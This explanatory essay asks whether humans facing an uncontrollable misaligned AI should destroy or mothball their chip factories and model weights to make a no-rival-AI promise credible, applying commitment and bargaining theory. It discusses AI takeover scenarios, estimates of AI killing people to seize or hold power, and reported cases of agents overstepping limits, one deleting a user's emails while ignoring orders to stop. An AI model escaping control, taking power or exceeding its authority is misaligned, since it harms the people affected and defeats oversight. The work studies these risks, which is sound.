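# Destroying or mothballing AI-building capacity to convince a misaligned AI

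## The bargain and the two ways to give up AI-building capacity

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Most research on such systems is about how to avoid building one, or how to catch it before it escapes human control. A much smaller literature considers what happens if one has escaped and neither side can defeat the other without unacceptable losses. The two sides might then strike a bargain. Humans would agree not to build a rival AI, meaning a new AI that could threaten the first one, and the misaligned AI would leave them an agreed share of safety, resources or self-rule.

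The offer is worth something to the AI only if the AI believes it. Humans could make it more believable by giving up their capacity to build a rival AI. They could destroy that capacity or mothball it, shutting it down but keeping it fit to run again. Destruction makes the promise easier to believe, but mothballing lets humans restart the capacity if the AI breaks its side of the bargain.

Nobody appears to have published a study of this exact choice, so the evidence has to come from related fields such as game theory, arms control and chip factory engineering. On the opening question of why an AI would care whether humans can build another one, there are only arguments and a few numbers offered as guesses.

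### The scenario

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) describes two ways humans could end up facing an AI they cannot remove. The AI might have made so many backup copies of itself that humans could not destroy them all without an extreme step, such as shutting down the internet or wrecking every existing computer. Or it might control weapons powerful enough that continuing to fight it would be ruinous.

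In either sketch, humans also still have chip factories, data centres and people who know how to train large models. The AI can hurt humanity badly but can't easily destroy it, and a long war would give humans time to train another AI.

### Why a second AI matters to the first

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, set out the basic argument in a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?*. The post is about an AI that is indifferent to people. Soares gives two independent reasons why it would kill them. The first is that people and the biosphere are matter and energy that the AI could use. The second is that people, having just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), could build another if left alone. People by themselves may stand no chance against the first system, but the next one they build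 might.

Soares expects that removing people would be easier for the AI than building all its infrastructure to withstand whatever they create next. In a footnote he adds that removal also sounds much easier than surveillance, which would have to catch every attempt at a competing AI while the people being watched worked to subvert the surveillance. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. In a second footnote, he writes that a capable AI would, he thinks, stop trading with people once it could turn their matter into better trading partners. He then corrects himself and says it would kill them before that, to keep them from creating other AIs.

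Soares compares two options for a misaligned AI, killing people and guarding against them. The bargain adds a third, in which people disable their own AI-building capacity and the AI only has to check that they did. Leaving people alive could then take the AI much less effort. But the bargain doesn't remove the AI's motive to take resources, which Soares gives plenty of weight. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described very smart systems rearranging the world for their own purposes while people die as a side effect. An AI with that motive and enough strength would have a reason to break the bargain later, even if humans had fully kept their side.

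Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the post that the chance of an AI takeover killing billions was nearer 50% than 99%, and he thought Soares had not explained why it should be 50% rather than 1%. He first objected that the post gave no quantities. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He also thought a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion. Another commenter estimated that several superintelligent guards per person would need little energy compared with what people use to stay alive. Christiano argued that with so few resources at stake, even a faint preference for keeping people around would be enough for an AI to spare them, so the real dispute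 is whether it would have that preference.

Soares granted that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation rather than keep the originals. In 2025, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky went further. They say in the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

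Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Soares is about an AI that has already won. Christiano is closer to Soares than he appears in their exchange when the AI has not yet won. He allowed that killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for a weak AI, and that such an AI might find it hard to be sure humans were no threat without killing them. The bargain is meant for an AI in roughly that position.

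Ryan Greenblatt's estimates point the same way. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) he guesses that, if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive die in expectation, with a 25% chance of literal extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. What helps here is the way he splits the total among causes:

- Industrial expansion, where people die because the AI's growth wrecks their habitat, has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity and a 15% chance of killing everyone.
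- An active wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, has about an 8% chance of causing mass death and a 4% chance of causing extinction.
- The takeover itself, including any killing that helps the AI hold on to power, kills about 25% of people in expectation and carries a 5% chance of extinction. (This estimate assumes that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone.)

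Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have at least some small motive to keep people alive. One commenter on the notes put it at no more than 10 to 15%, so the probability is very uncertain. By Greenblatt's reasoning, a small motive mostly helps against the first cause on the list, industrial growth, because protecting people from it takes few of the AI's resources. It is unlikely to restrain an AI that kills to win or to stay in power. He expects more such deaths when the AI is weaker, and he notes that an AI without total dominance might improve its odds of keeping power by exterminating most people, since they still threaten it somewhat.

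So a little kindness in the AI would not protect people in the scenario. Reducing the threat they pose to the AI might, and that is the best argument for offering to give up AI-building capacity. But a threat can also protect the side that makes it. Greenblatt's figures do not show which effect is larger, partly because his definition of takeover excludes cases where the AI gains its power through deals with humans that it largely honors. His 50% figure therefore applies to a world where no bargain held.

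Keeping the capacity in storage could be dangerous if it is ever used. In his comment, Christiano thought the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover was conflict between powerful AI systems, each grabbing resources from people or developing recklessly fast to beat the other. A rival AI built in self-defence would start that kind of conflict. Soares doubts that such fights would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If Christiano is right, the stored capacity may still deter the AI from breaking its word, but using it could kill a great many of the people it was meant to save.

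### Why a promise alone is weak

A promise never to build another AI would be hard to rely on, because the officials who signed it would be out of office in twenty years. Even if every government agreed to stop, a firm, a breakaway military unit or a rich faction could restart the work, and a single success anywhere would break the promise.

Carlsmith considered a related question, whether early accidents with misaligned AI would persuade people to stop, and was not optimistic. He thought some actors might continue even if the danger were widely known, because they rated the risk lower or would accept it for profit, power or competitive advantage. Their progress would put pressure on more cautious actors. He compared this to climate change, which is still a growing problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s. An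 AI deciding whether to trust a human promise could consider the same history. The temptation to build AI might even be stronger under the bargain, since some people would see a rival AI as a liberator.

Carlsmith also points to more encouraging cases. The United States cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, nuclear weapons spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely left human cloning alone. These cases show that restraint can last for decades, but they are less reassuring to a party that a single breach could destroy.

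States face a version of this problem with each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) covers how a country whose AI systems could easily overpower its adversaries might convince them that it won't. It lists unsolved technical problems in proving claims about AI systems to a suspicious outsider, and suggests that an agreement among several countries may allow stronger forms of restraint than one country could manage alone. It also raises the possibility that a state that becomes good at binding itself may be easier to coerce, because adversaries can demand commitments that go beyond what is reasonable. This danger is probably worse in the bargain with a misaligned AI, because the side making the promise may well be the weaker one, and an AI that has seen humans scrap their factories on request has learned that it can make demands.

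It may also be unclear who the other party to the bargain is. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that with present-day systems, it is unclear whether humans would be negotiating with a single chat session or the underlying model, and whether a deal with one would bind the rest. An escaped AI running as thousands of copies could pose the same problem. If humans destroyed all their AI-building capacity on the word of one copy, they would have no leverage left over the others. Some writers also doubt that a misaligned AI would keep a promise once it no longer needed to.

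### What humans would be giving up

AI-building capacity has four parts, some much harder to get rid of than others. Chip factories and their tools are the most conspicuous; Carlsmith noted in 2021 that a single factory cost billions of dollars. Existing AI chips are numerous and small enough to move by truck. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, can be copied like any other file. The fourth part is the people and methods needed to train a powerful AI, and no one can erase what people know without doing something monstrous to them.

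Destruction means dismantling AI-building capacity so that humans can regain it only by rebuilding it. At a chip factory, crews would take apart the lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and cut the optics into scrap. Data centres would send their AI chips to industrial shredders, and operators would wipe the model weights from every drive they knew about. Some capacity would always survive, including hidden chips, copied weights on drives the operators did not know about, and the memories of engineers. Because of this residual capacity, destruction would in practice delay AI development for a long time rather than end it permanently.

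Mothballing would leave a chip factory standing. Workers would drain its chemical lines and seal its clean rooms under dry, filtered air, and a small crew would stay to keep the machines from decaying. The chips would sit in a guarded warehouse and the model weights on disconnected drives in a vault, perhaps with the keys split among several governments. This stored capacity is the reserve. A government that changed its mind would send the staff back in to restart the factory. The restart time would presumably be shorter than the rebuild time for destroyed capacity, though how much shorter is an important engineering question.

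Humans could also combine the two methods, for instance by scrapping the factories and storing a limited stock of chips. Neither method could cover every chip on Earth, because the misaligned AI needs some chips to run on and would insist on keeping them.

Game theorists would call destruction a commitment, an act that makes a promise or threat believable by removing or penalising the option of going back on it, as when an army burns the bridge behind it. It would also be a costly signal, an act that reveals intentions because someone with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. A government that secretly planned to build a rival AI would be unlikely to destroy its own chips unless it had hidden others. Mothballing is a weaker signal because a government that planned to cheat might be willing to lose money on idle factories.

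For the AI, a reserve carries two risks. The first is an unprovoked restart, in which humans break the bargain and a rival AI gets past the misaligned one (probability *q*). The second is a retaliatory restart, in which the AI attacks and humans still manage to use the reserve to build a rival (probability *r*). A high *q* gives the AI a reason to refuse the bargain or to strike before humans can cheat, while a high *r* gives it a reason not to attack. Humans would like *q* to be low and *r* to be high, but both depend on the same factories and chips, so destroying them lowers both probabilities and mothballing them keeps both up.

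A reserve of working chips might deter an AI from attacking, but it might also tempt the AI to attack in order to steal them. Carlsmith lists computing power among the resources a power-seeking AI would most want, since it could use the extra chips to run more copies of itself or train new systems.

### When the question arises

Humans don't need to bargain with an AI that is weak enough to shut down. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) lists cases from early 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their authorised limits. One agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and another deleted its user's emails while ignoring her commands to stop. None of these agents was close to being impossible for humans to remove.

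An AI powerful enough to disarm humanity quickly has no use for a bargain, because it could stop humans from building a rival without their agreement. Whether a misaligned AI would ever become that powerful is disputed. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists this among the questions the book leaves open.

The choice between destruction and mothballing belongs to the range in between, and there are reasons to think such a range could exist. Carlsmith stresses that an AI can be more capable than humans without being omnipotent. It may need more chips or slow physical experiments before it can improve itself, and it may have to contend with other misaligned AIs or with human defenders who have AI tools of their own. If humans could not remove it, or would not accept what removal would involve, he thinks they might compromise by sharing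 power with it or confining it to a limited domain. He finds these scenarios strange to imagine and does not analyse them in depth. He says things would probably be quite dire by then, and he doubts the arrangement would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons and chances to gain more power.

Human leverage comes from what the AI still needs from people and the harm they can do to it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) assumes that both shrink relative to the AI as it grows more capable. Mothballed equipment that deters an attack in the first year of the bargain may therefore deter nothing by the tenth, when the AI could seize it before people could reach it. Destroying the factories would never provide that protection, but any trust it earned would come at the start, while the AI still had a reason to deal.

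## Commitment theory and why an irreversible act can make a promise believable

The case for destruction rests on the counterintuitive idea that people can gain by having fewer choices. The American economist Thomas Schelling did more than anyone to develop it. In the 1950s and 1960s he applied game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will choose, to nuclear threats. A threat to start a nuclear war was hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A promise never to build a rival AI is similarly hard to believe because humans might later be better off breaking it.

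### Burning the bridge

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes an army with a bridge behind it. The enemy expects the army to retreat if he keeps advancing, since soldiers who can retreat will probably prefer that to dying. The army then burns the bridge, which gives it no more men or guns, but the enemy now has to decide whether to attack soldiers who can only fight. If he doesn't want to, he stops, and the army never has to carry out its threat to fight.

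In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) gives a numerical example of a crisis in which two sides each decide whether to escalate. If only one escalates, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both escalate, each loses 5, and if neither does, nothing changes. When both sides are free to choose, Slantchev's preferred prediction is that each escalates at random one time in five, for an average loss of 0.2 each. If one side first makes it impossible for itself to back down, its opponent would lose 5 by escalating and only 1 by giving way, so the opponent gives way and the committed side gains 1. Slantchev adds that this works only if the opponent can see the restriction and nobody can undo it.

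Humans who scrapped their chip factories would be giving up an option, like an army that cuts off its own retreat. But the army keeps its weapons and wants the enemy to believe a threat to fight, whereas humans would be giving up their weapon so that the AI believes a promise not to fight. If the other side attacks anyway, the army can still fight back, but humans would have dismantled their best means of hurting the AI.

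Schelling thought the logic covered more than retreats. He described American commitments abroad as a process of "surrendering and destroying options" that the government might otherwise find too attractive in an emergency. When deterrence fails, he wrote, it is usually because someone thought he saw an option the government had failed to dispose of. An AI would see a mothballed chip factory as that kind of option.

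### A promise to a kidnapper

A case in *The Strategy of Conflict* by Schelling (1980) is closer to the bargain. A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but they may find no way to make the promise believable, even though both want to, because he will have every reason to talk once he is free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner give the kidnapper material for blackmail, either by confessing to something he has already done or, if he has nothing to confess, by doing something of the kind while the kidnapper watches. The prisoner would then keep quiet for fear that the kidnapper would expose him.

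The misaligned AI is in the kidnapper's position and humanity is in the prisoner's, since people would have their best chance to build a rival after the AI had left them alone. Schelling's prisoner keeps the ability to talk but gives the kidnapper a way to punish him for it. Destroying AI-building capacity would instead remove the ability, as if the prisoner could forget the kidnapper's face. That would protect the kidnapper better than blackmail, but only if the prisoner forgot everything. People with hidden chips and copied model weights would still be dangerous to the AI, just as a prisoner who remembered the licence plate would be to the kidnapper.

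Most promises between people rely on penalties. Schelling points out that textbooks count the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that no one could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) lists ways that people or machines could bind themselves, including reputation, contracts, trusted hardware and handing the decision to a third party. It notes that each of these depends on some social infrastructure. There is no court above both humanity and an escaped AI, and a reputation for honesty might mean little to people who thought a single betrayal would free them of the AI for good. The paper also mentions commitments that an agent can make alone, by moving first, sinking costs or destroying some of its own options. These need no court, which is much of the appeal of destroying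 AI-building capacity.

Schelling gives the example of two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and may have to make it useless to do so. Chip factories resemble the island in that the AI could seize and use them too, so scrapping them would deny them to both sides. But humans would sacrifice more, because they would lose an industry they use for many other purposes, while the AI would keep the chips it runs on.

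### A promise with no conditions

Humans would like to promise the AI that they won't build a rival as long as it leaves them alone. Destroying their AI-building capacity can't make the promise conditional, because it stops them from building a rival however the AI behaves.

In one of Schelling's games, which has the structure that humans need, a player can get a good result only by threatening to hurt both sides if the other player misbehaves and also promising not to exploit him if he behaves. The threat alone fails because the other player expects to be exploited whatever he does, and the promise alone fails because he can take advantage of it. Mothballing would give humans only the threat. Destruction would give them only the promise and would take away some of their bargaining power.

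But the threat is useful only if the AI believes that good behaviour will spare it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling notes that "one more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he also believes that stopping will save him. An enemy who thinks an attack is coming regardless has more reason to strike, and to strike soon. A later article, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the "assurance dilemma", in which even a severe and fully credible threat can fail because the target doubts the assurance that comes with it. In the bargain, a high *r*, the chance of a retaliatory restart, does little good if *q*, the chance of an unprovoked one, is also high. If a rival AI were the only thing the misaligned AI feared, it would do better to attack whenever *q* was above *r*.

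Humans might try to make mothballing conditional, so that they could restart the reserve only after an attack. Schelling mentions a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise if an enemy attacked, whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. The guards of a chip warehouse could have the opposite instruction, to treat every order to restart as false unless the AI had attacked. In theory this lowers *q* without changing *r*, but a government can repeal its own directive, and the AI would have to believe that the guards would defy the people who pay them. Somebody would also have to decide what counted as an attack.

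Mothballing is also vulnerable to what Schelling called "salami tactics", getting around a commitment in steps too small to provoke a response. Technicians at a mothballed factory might power up one machine to check it, then run some test wafers, then keep a production line powered on the grounds that this preserves it better. No single step would clearly break the bargain. Rebuilding a demolished factory would be much harder to pass off as maintenance, because it starts with pouring concrete.

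### Tying hands and sinking costs

Destruction can help as a commitment, by taking away an option. It could also help as a signal, by showing the AI what humans intend. Writers on international relations often confused the two, as Martin remarked in *International Institutions* (2010), until the political scientist James Fearon clearly distinguished them.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their statements believable. They can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a later penalty, such as voters' anger, if they don't follow through. Or they can sink costs by spending money now, for instance on mobilising troops. That money is gone whatever the leader does next, so spending it can show that she cares about the issue, but it doesn't penalise her for backing down. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal,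 and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

Destruction both sinks costs and ties humans' hands. The factories' value is lost, and anyone who later wants to build a rival AI has to pay to replace them. Mothballing mostly sinks costs, because humans can still break their promise by paying to restart the factories. How much more tightly destruction ties their hands therefore depends on how much longer it takes to rebuild a factory than to restart one. If restarting a factory after fifteen idle years took almost as long as building a new one, there would be little difference.

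The commitment effect doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. Even if a government scrapped its factories in bad faith or under pressure, the AI would be safer. The commitment also binds later governments, which had no part in the decision, whereas the AI can learn from a signal only about the people who sent it. If a bargain has to last a long time, the commitment is therefore probably worth more to the AI than the signal.

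Fearon's finding that nobody bluffs may not hold when a costly signal also changes the chance of winning a war. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) modelled mobilisation as costing money regardless of the outcome and improving a country's chance of winning, and found that bluffing was possible. Destruction reduces the ability to fight, so this result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to rely on the simpler models. Humans would be able to bluff if they had hidden chips.

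### What the AI could learn from the choice

Suppose the AI initially thinks there is a 50% chance that humans plan to restart building AI. If humans would mothball their capacity whether or not they were sincere about the bargain, seeing them do it gives the AI no evidence of their sincerity, and its estimate stays at 50%. But if only sincere humans would destroy the capacity, the estimate falls to zero when the AI sees them destroy it.

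In practice, the choice would only partly reveal whether the humans are sincere. Suppose there are 100 equally likely versions of the situation, and the humans are sincere in 50 of them. Insincere humans destroy their visible capacity in 10 cases, because they have hidden chips, and mothball it in the other 40. Sincere humans destroy it in 25 cases and mothball it in 25, since they may still be afraid of the AI. Destruction then happens in 35 cases, 10 of them insincere, so an AI that sees it should put the probability of a planned restart at about 29%. Mothballing happens in 65 cases, 40 of them insincere, so the probability after mothballing is about 62%.

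In this version, mothballing makes the AI more suspicious than it was at the start, because humans could have destroyed their factories but chose to store them, and fear is only one possible reason for that choice. The 29% also overstates the danger after destruction, because it is the chance that humans want to restart, and they would still have to do it with whatever they had hidden.

Mothballing might earn trust more slowly. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that time confirms the assurance behind a deterrent threat, since the promise holds each day that the enemy stays back and nobody shoots. If insincere humans had a 20% chance of restarting in any given year, five quiet years would lower the AI's estimate that the humans are insincere from 50% to about 25%, and ten would lower it to about 10%. But the AI is exposed to a restart during all of those years. And if insincere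 humans were patient enough to wait for the best moment, the AI would learn very little from a quiet decade.

### When sincere people can afford the signal

The example depends on insincere humans mostly refusing to destroy their capacity. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when this kind of assumption holds. In his model, trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. The concession therefore has to carry a risk that only sincere players would accept.

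To use invented numbers, suppose the AI's belief in the promise is worth 10 to both sincere and insincere humans. If they destroy their AI-building capacity, both lose their fallback against an attack, which they value at 6. Insincere humans also lose the rival AI they were planning to build, worth another 8 to them.

| | Sincere humans | Insincere humans |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the AI believes the promise | +10 | +10 |
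| Loss of the fallback | −6 | −6 |
| Loss of the planned rival AI | 0 | −8 |
| Net result of destruction | +4 | −4 |

Only sincere humans destroy their capacity, so the AI can tell them apart from insincere ones. In general, this happens when the gain from being believed is larger than the value of the fallback but smaller than the combined value of the fallback and the planned rival.

This separation is easy to lose. If the fallback is worth 12 instead of 6, nobody destroys capacity, so sincere humans can't prove their sincerity this way. If the planned rival is worth only 3, sincere and insincere humans both gain by destroying capacity, so the AI learns nothing about their intentions. The AI would still be safer then, because the destruction would work as a commitment.

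How much humans value the fallback depends on how far they trust the AI. If they were certain that it would keep its side of the bargain, they would never need the fallback and would lose little by destroying it, but if they expected betrayal, the fallback might be worth more to them than anything the AI could offer. So even completely honest humans might refuse to destroy it to signal their honesty. The AI could make destruction more likely by first doing something to reassure the humans.

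Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe a disagreement among scholars about how often a suitable concession exists. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other. Their opponents think a benign state should always be able to find a signal that is "costly enough to be credible, but not too costly to risk sending".

Montgomery (2006) is more pessimistic in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, arguing that states can reveal good motives without endangering themselves only under narrow conditions. Observers must be able to distinguish offensive forces from defensive ones, and neither attack nor defence can have the advantage. When defence has the advantage, every state adopts defensive forces whatever its motives, so a state has to make large concessions to show that it is benign. His examples are the naval race between Britain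 and Germany, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control.

The bargain fails the first of Montgomery's conditions about as badly as it could. A country can sometimes give up its bombers and keep its bunkers, but humans can't divide AI-building capacity this way, because the same factories serve both self-defence and surprise attack. Any concession big enough to reassure the AI would probably leave people vulnerable to it.

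### Hostages and instalments

Businesses face a milder form of this problem. A supplier that builds a plant useful to only one customer will want that customer to pledge something it would lose by walking away. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, calls such pledges hostages. He distinguishes credible commitments, reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes alone to get ahead of the other. He writes that both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments.

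Destroying the factories would be irreversible, but it wouldn't be reciprocal, and it wouldn't give the AI a hostage. A hostage gives its owner a reason to keep a promise because the owner can still get it back. Once the factories are destroyed, humans have lost them whether or not they keep their word.

A mothballed reserve could serve as a hostage if humans stored it where the AI could wreck it at the first sign of a restart. Humans would then have something to lose by cheating. But the AI could also wreck it on the first day of a surprise attack, and *r* would collapse. A proper exchange of hostages would require one from the AI too. The AI might place some of the data centres it runs on within reach of human weapons, although it would risk little if it had backup copies elsewhere.

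Schelling also suggests dividing a promise into instalments. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they take turns paying small amounts, neither risks more than one payment. Humans could likewise scrap a few factories at a time, with the AI at each stage handing over part of what it had agreed to.

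This would be a sensible way to begin, but giving up factories doesn't add up the way donating money does. Half a million dollars is half as useful to the Red Cross as a million. If half of the world's advanced chip factories remained, they might still be enough to build a rival AI, and so might a tenth of them, given more time. The early instalments could therefore leave the AI nearly as worried as before. It would care most about the last ones, which humans would be most afraid to give up.

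### Whether governments tie their hands

Schelling may be right about what makes a promise believable but may overestimate how willing governments are to bind themselves. Reiter (2025), a political scientist, argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states rarely tie their hands. His evidence comes mainly from the Cold War, including the crises that Schelling used to illustrate the theory.

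West Berlin illustrates the disagreement. Schelling asked what 7,000 American soldiers could do against the Soviet army, and answered that they could die, in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop there. Reiter concludes that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not use small deployments in Europe to tie their own hands this way. He also finds that the treaty behind every alliance since 1945 is worded loosely enough that a member can stay out of a war without breaking it. According to Reiter, even Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, did not give computers the power to start a nuclear war.

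His explanation is that leaders are terrified of being dragged into the wrong war, so they would rather sink costs, which makes a commitment more believable and still leaves them free to change their minds. When they do tie their hands, they tie them as loosely as they think they can. This suggests that governments in the bargain would choose mothballing, which is expensive and visible but reversible.

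Reiter doesn't rule out that tying hands can work. He thinks states avoid some of these tools because the tools would be binding. His argument covers only commitments to go to war, and he expects people to accept more binding arrangements where credibility is worth more to them than flexibility.

A defender of Schelling could add that a threat can work with less credibility than a promise. A 10% chance of nuclear war is enough to frighten almost any government, so a loose commitment to defend an ally can still deter an attack. But a promise that humans have a 90% chance of keeping is much less comforting to an AI that could be destroyed if they break it. Commitments with escape clauses may have been enough during the Cold War because states were mostly trying to frighten each other. An AI that needs reassurance could reasonably ask for firmer commitments.

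This reply explains why the AI might insist on destruction, but it doesn't make humans any more likely to agree. The leaders Reiter describes fear that losing flexibility could force them into a war they don't want. Under the bargain, the equivalent risk is facing a treacherous AI with nothing in reserve. Governments that won't join an alliance without an escape clause seem unlikely to destroy their chips for an AI they don't trust. If they commit themselves as loosely as Reiter expects, they might offer to scrap their oldest factories and mothball the newest, which would give the AI little reassurance.

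## Bargaining theory and what humans lose by destroying the capacity

Bargaining theory gives governments a reason to refuse to scrap their last means of defence. What a side gets from a deal depends on what it could get without one. Destroying their AI-building capacity would make humans easier to trust but would also weaken their bargaining position, so they could end up with worse terms even if the AI never attacked.

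### Why two sides fight at all

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two sides fight instead of agreeing on a peaceful division. War destroys things, so they have less to share after it than before. Both know this in advance, and some peaceful division ought to leave each of them better off than fighting would.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a version of the bargaining model with simple arithmetic. Suppose a misaligned AI and humanity are dividing everything they both want. The AI has a 70% chance of winning a war, the winner takes all, and the fighting destroys 20% of the total. By fighting, the AI can expect 56% of the original total (70% of the remaining 80%) and humans can expect 24%. Peace preserves the 20% that war would destroy, so both sides prefer any deal that gives humans between 24% and 44% to fighting.

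Fearon finds two good reasons why rational opponents might still fight. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and can gain by lying about it. The other is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal it will later want to break. Both problems affect the bargain. Humans would like the AI to think that they could restart a mothballed reserve quickly after an attack and would never restart it otherwise. They would claim this whether or not it was true, so the claim alone should not convince the AI.

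Now suppose that humans scrap their capacity and the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%. War would then give the AI 72% and humans 8%, and a peaceful deal would give humans between 8% and 28%. If the two sides always split the savings from peace evenly, the human share falls from 34% to 18% even though no war takes place. The AI might have to offer something in return, but it would have to keep providing it after humans could no longer enforce the deal.

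### A concession that weakens the side making it

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied concessions of this kind. In his model, two states divide a territory over many rounds. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. A state's chance of winning a war depends on how much land it held in the previous round, so giving up land makes it weaker in the next one.

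Fearon found that the threatened state gives up land rather than fight, as long as a small loss of land causes only a small loss of strength. Each time, the other state asks for the most its opponent will give up to avoid a war. The two eventually settle into a rough balance if extra land adds little to a state's strength, but if it adds a lot, the larger state absorbs all or nearly all of the smaller one. There is still no war, because a state with almost nothing left would rather give up its sovereignty than suffer a defeat as well, so judging the bargain only by whether it keeps the peace would miss this loss.

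War becomes possible when one small concession causes a sudden drop in the conceding state's strength. Fearon's example is land on the far side of a river or mountain range, which gives whoever takes it a military advantage. The stronger state would like to promise not to exploit the advantage, but both sides know it would break the promise. In Fearon's model, a drop of any size can lead to war if the states care enough about the future. Powell shows that this result depends on war's losses being tiny compared with the value of an endless future. If war destroys a fixed fraction of everything, the drop has to be large.

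With the numbers above, patient humans whose only choices were to concede or fight would fight only if scrapping the factories raised the AI's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, from 70% to above 95%. Even the best deal left to them would then be worth less than the 24% they could expect from war now. If scrapping the factories raised the AI's chance to 90%, humans would be worse off but would still do better to concede than to fight.

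AI-building capacity is probably more like the mountain pass than ordinary farmland, because the last few chip factories matter far more than the first. Humans might therefore cooperate for years and then refuse to give up the last ones. Fearon's model exaggerates the danger in one respect, because captured land strengthens the state that takes it, while a scrapped factory gives the AI no new weapons. Scrapping it also removes one of the AI's reasons to attack.

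Mothballing creates the same problem for the AI. Powell's general rule is that fighting breaks out when power is about to shift by more than the amount that peace would save. Suppose the AI is certain that humans will restart their reserve, and that this will cut its chance of winning from 70% to 40%. If it fights now, it can expect 56% of what is at stake. If it waits, humans will be strong enough to demand at least 48%, leaving it at most 52%, so it does better by attacking. Humans could prevent this by destroying the reserve in advance, but they would then lose a large amount of power themselves.

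How humans store the reserve also matters. Powell finds that a first-strike advantage has the same effect as any other shift in power, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. In the example, no peaceful division is safe if striking first rather than second changes a side's odds by more than 25 points. If humans kept all their chips in one warehouse near the coast, the AI might gain an advantage that large by bombing it.

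Powell describes another cause of war. Even when a state doesn't fear broken promises, it may fight because deterring an enemy forever would take more resources than trying to remove the threat once. An AI could reason this way about a reserve that humans never touched, if it had to watch the warehouse for centuries and keep enough force ready to stop a restart.

### An opponent that keeps growing

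Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power. It leaves out much stronger systems because conflict harms the stronger side less as the gap in power widens, so that side has less reason to bargain, just as people do not negotiate with ant-hills. The bargain therefore makes sense in about the same range of power that Goldstein considers, and he thinks war is relatively likely in that range.

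Part of his reasoning is that the two sides would disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the war would involve new kinds of weapons, and AIs and humans may interpret the same evidence differently. A reserve would give them one more thing to disagree about. If humans thought they had a 40% chance of getting it to work after an attack and the AI thought they had a 10% chance, the AI might attack while humans still believed the reserve was deterring it.

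Goldstein also expects the AI's power to keep growing, sometimes in jumps, as it gets more data and computing power or learns to improve itself. A division that matched the two sides' strength in the first year would no longer match it in the fifth, and the AI could demand new terms. Destroying the capacity would make this worse for humans by keeping their own strength low. It would also cut off one supply of new chips to the AI, but mothballing the factories would do the same.

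One of Goldstein's remedies is to cap increases in AI capability. Humans could reasonably ask for such a cap in return for destroying their factories, since each side would give up future power. But the trade is lopsided, because the AI could break its cap with a software improvement, while humans would have to rebuild factories to go back on their side.

His remaining worry is that humans and AIs may have few limits that both sides can recognise. Countries at war can agree to spare each other's cities because both have them, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. He suggests giving AI systems some territory to create more common ground. This argument slightly favours destruction, because "no chip factories" is a limit both sides can easily see, whereas mothballing leaves room for small, gradual violations (salami tactics).

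### How much leverage humans need

Goldstein and Powell compare peace with war, but a peaceful deal could still leave people worse off than they were before AI existed. Mohseni works out when a deal can avoid that. In his model, humans and an AI that doesn't care about them divide a fixed stock of resources. Three quantities matter:

- *x_h* is the share humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.
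- *θ* is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help.
- *γ* is the cost humans can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.

The AI will prefer a deal that keeps humans above their old standard of living to no deal only if

*x_h* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

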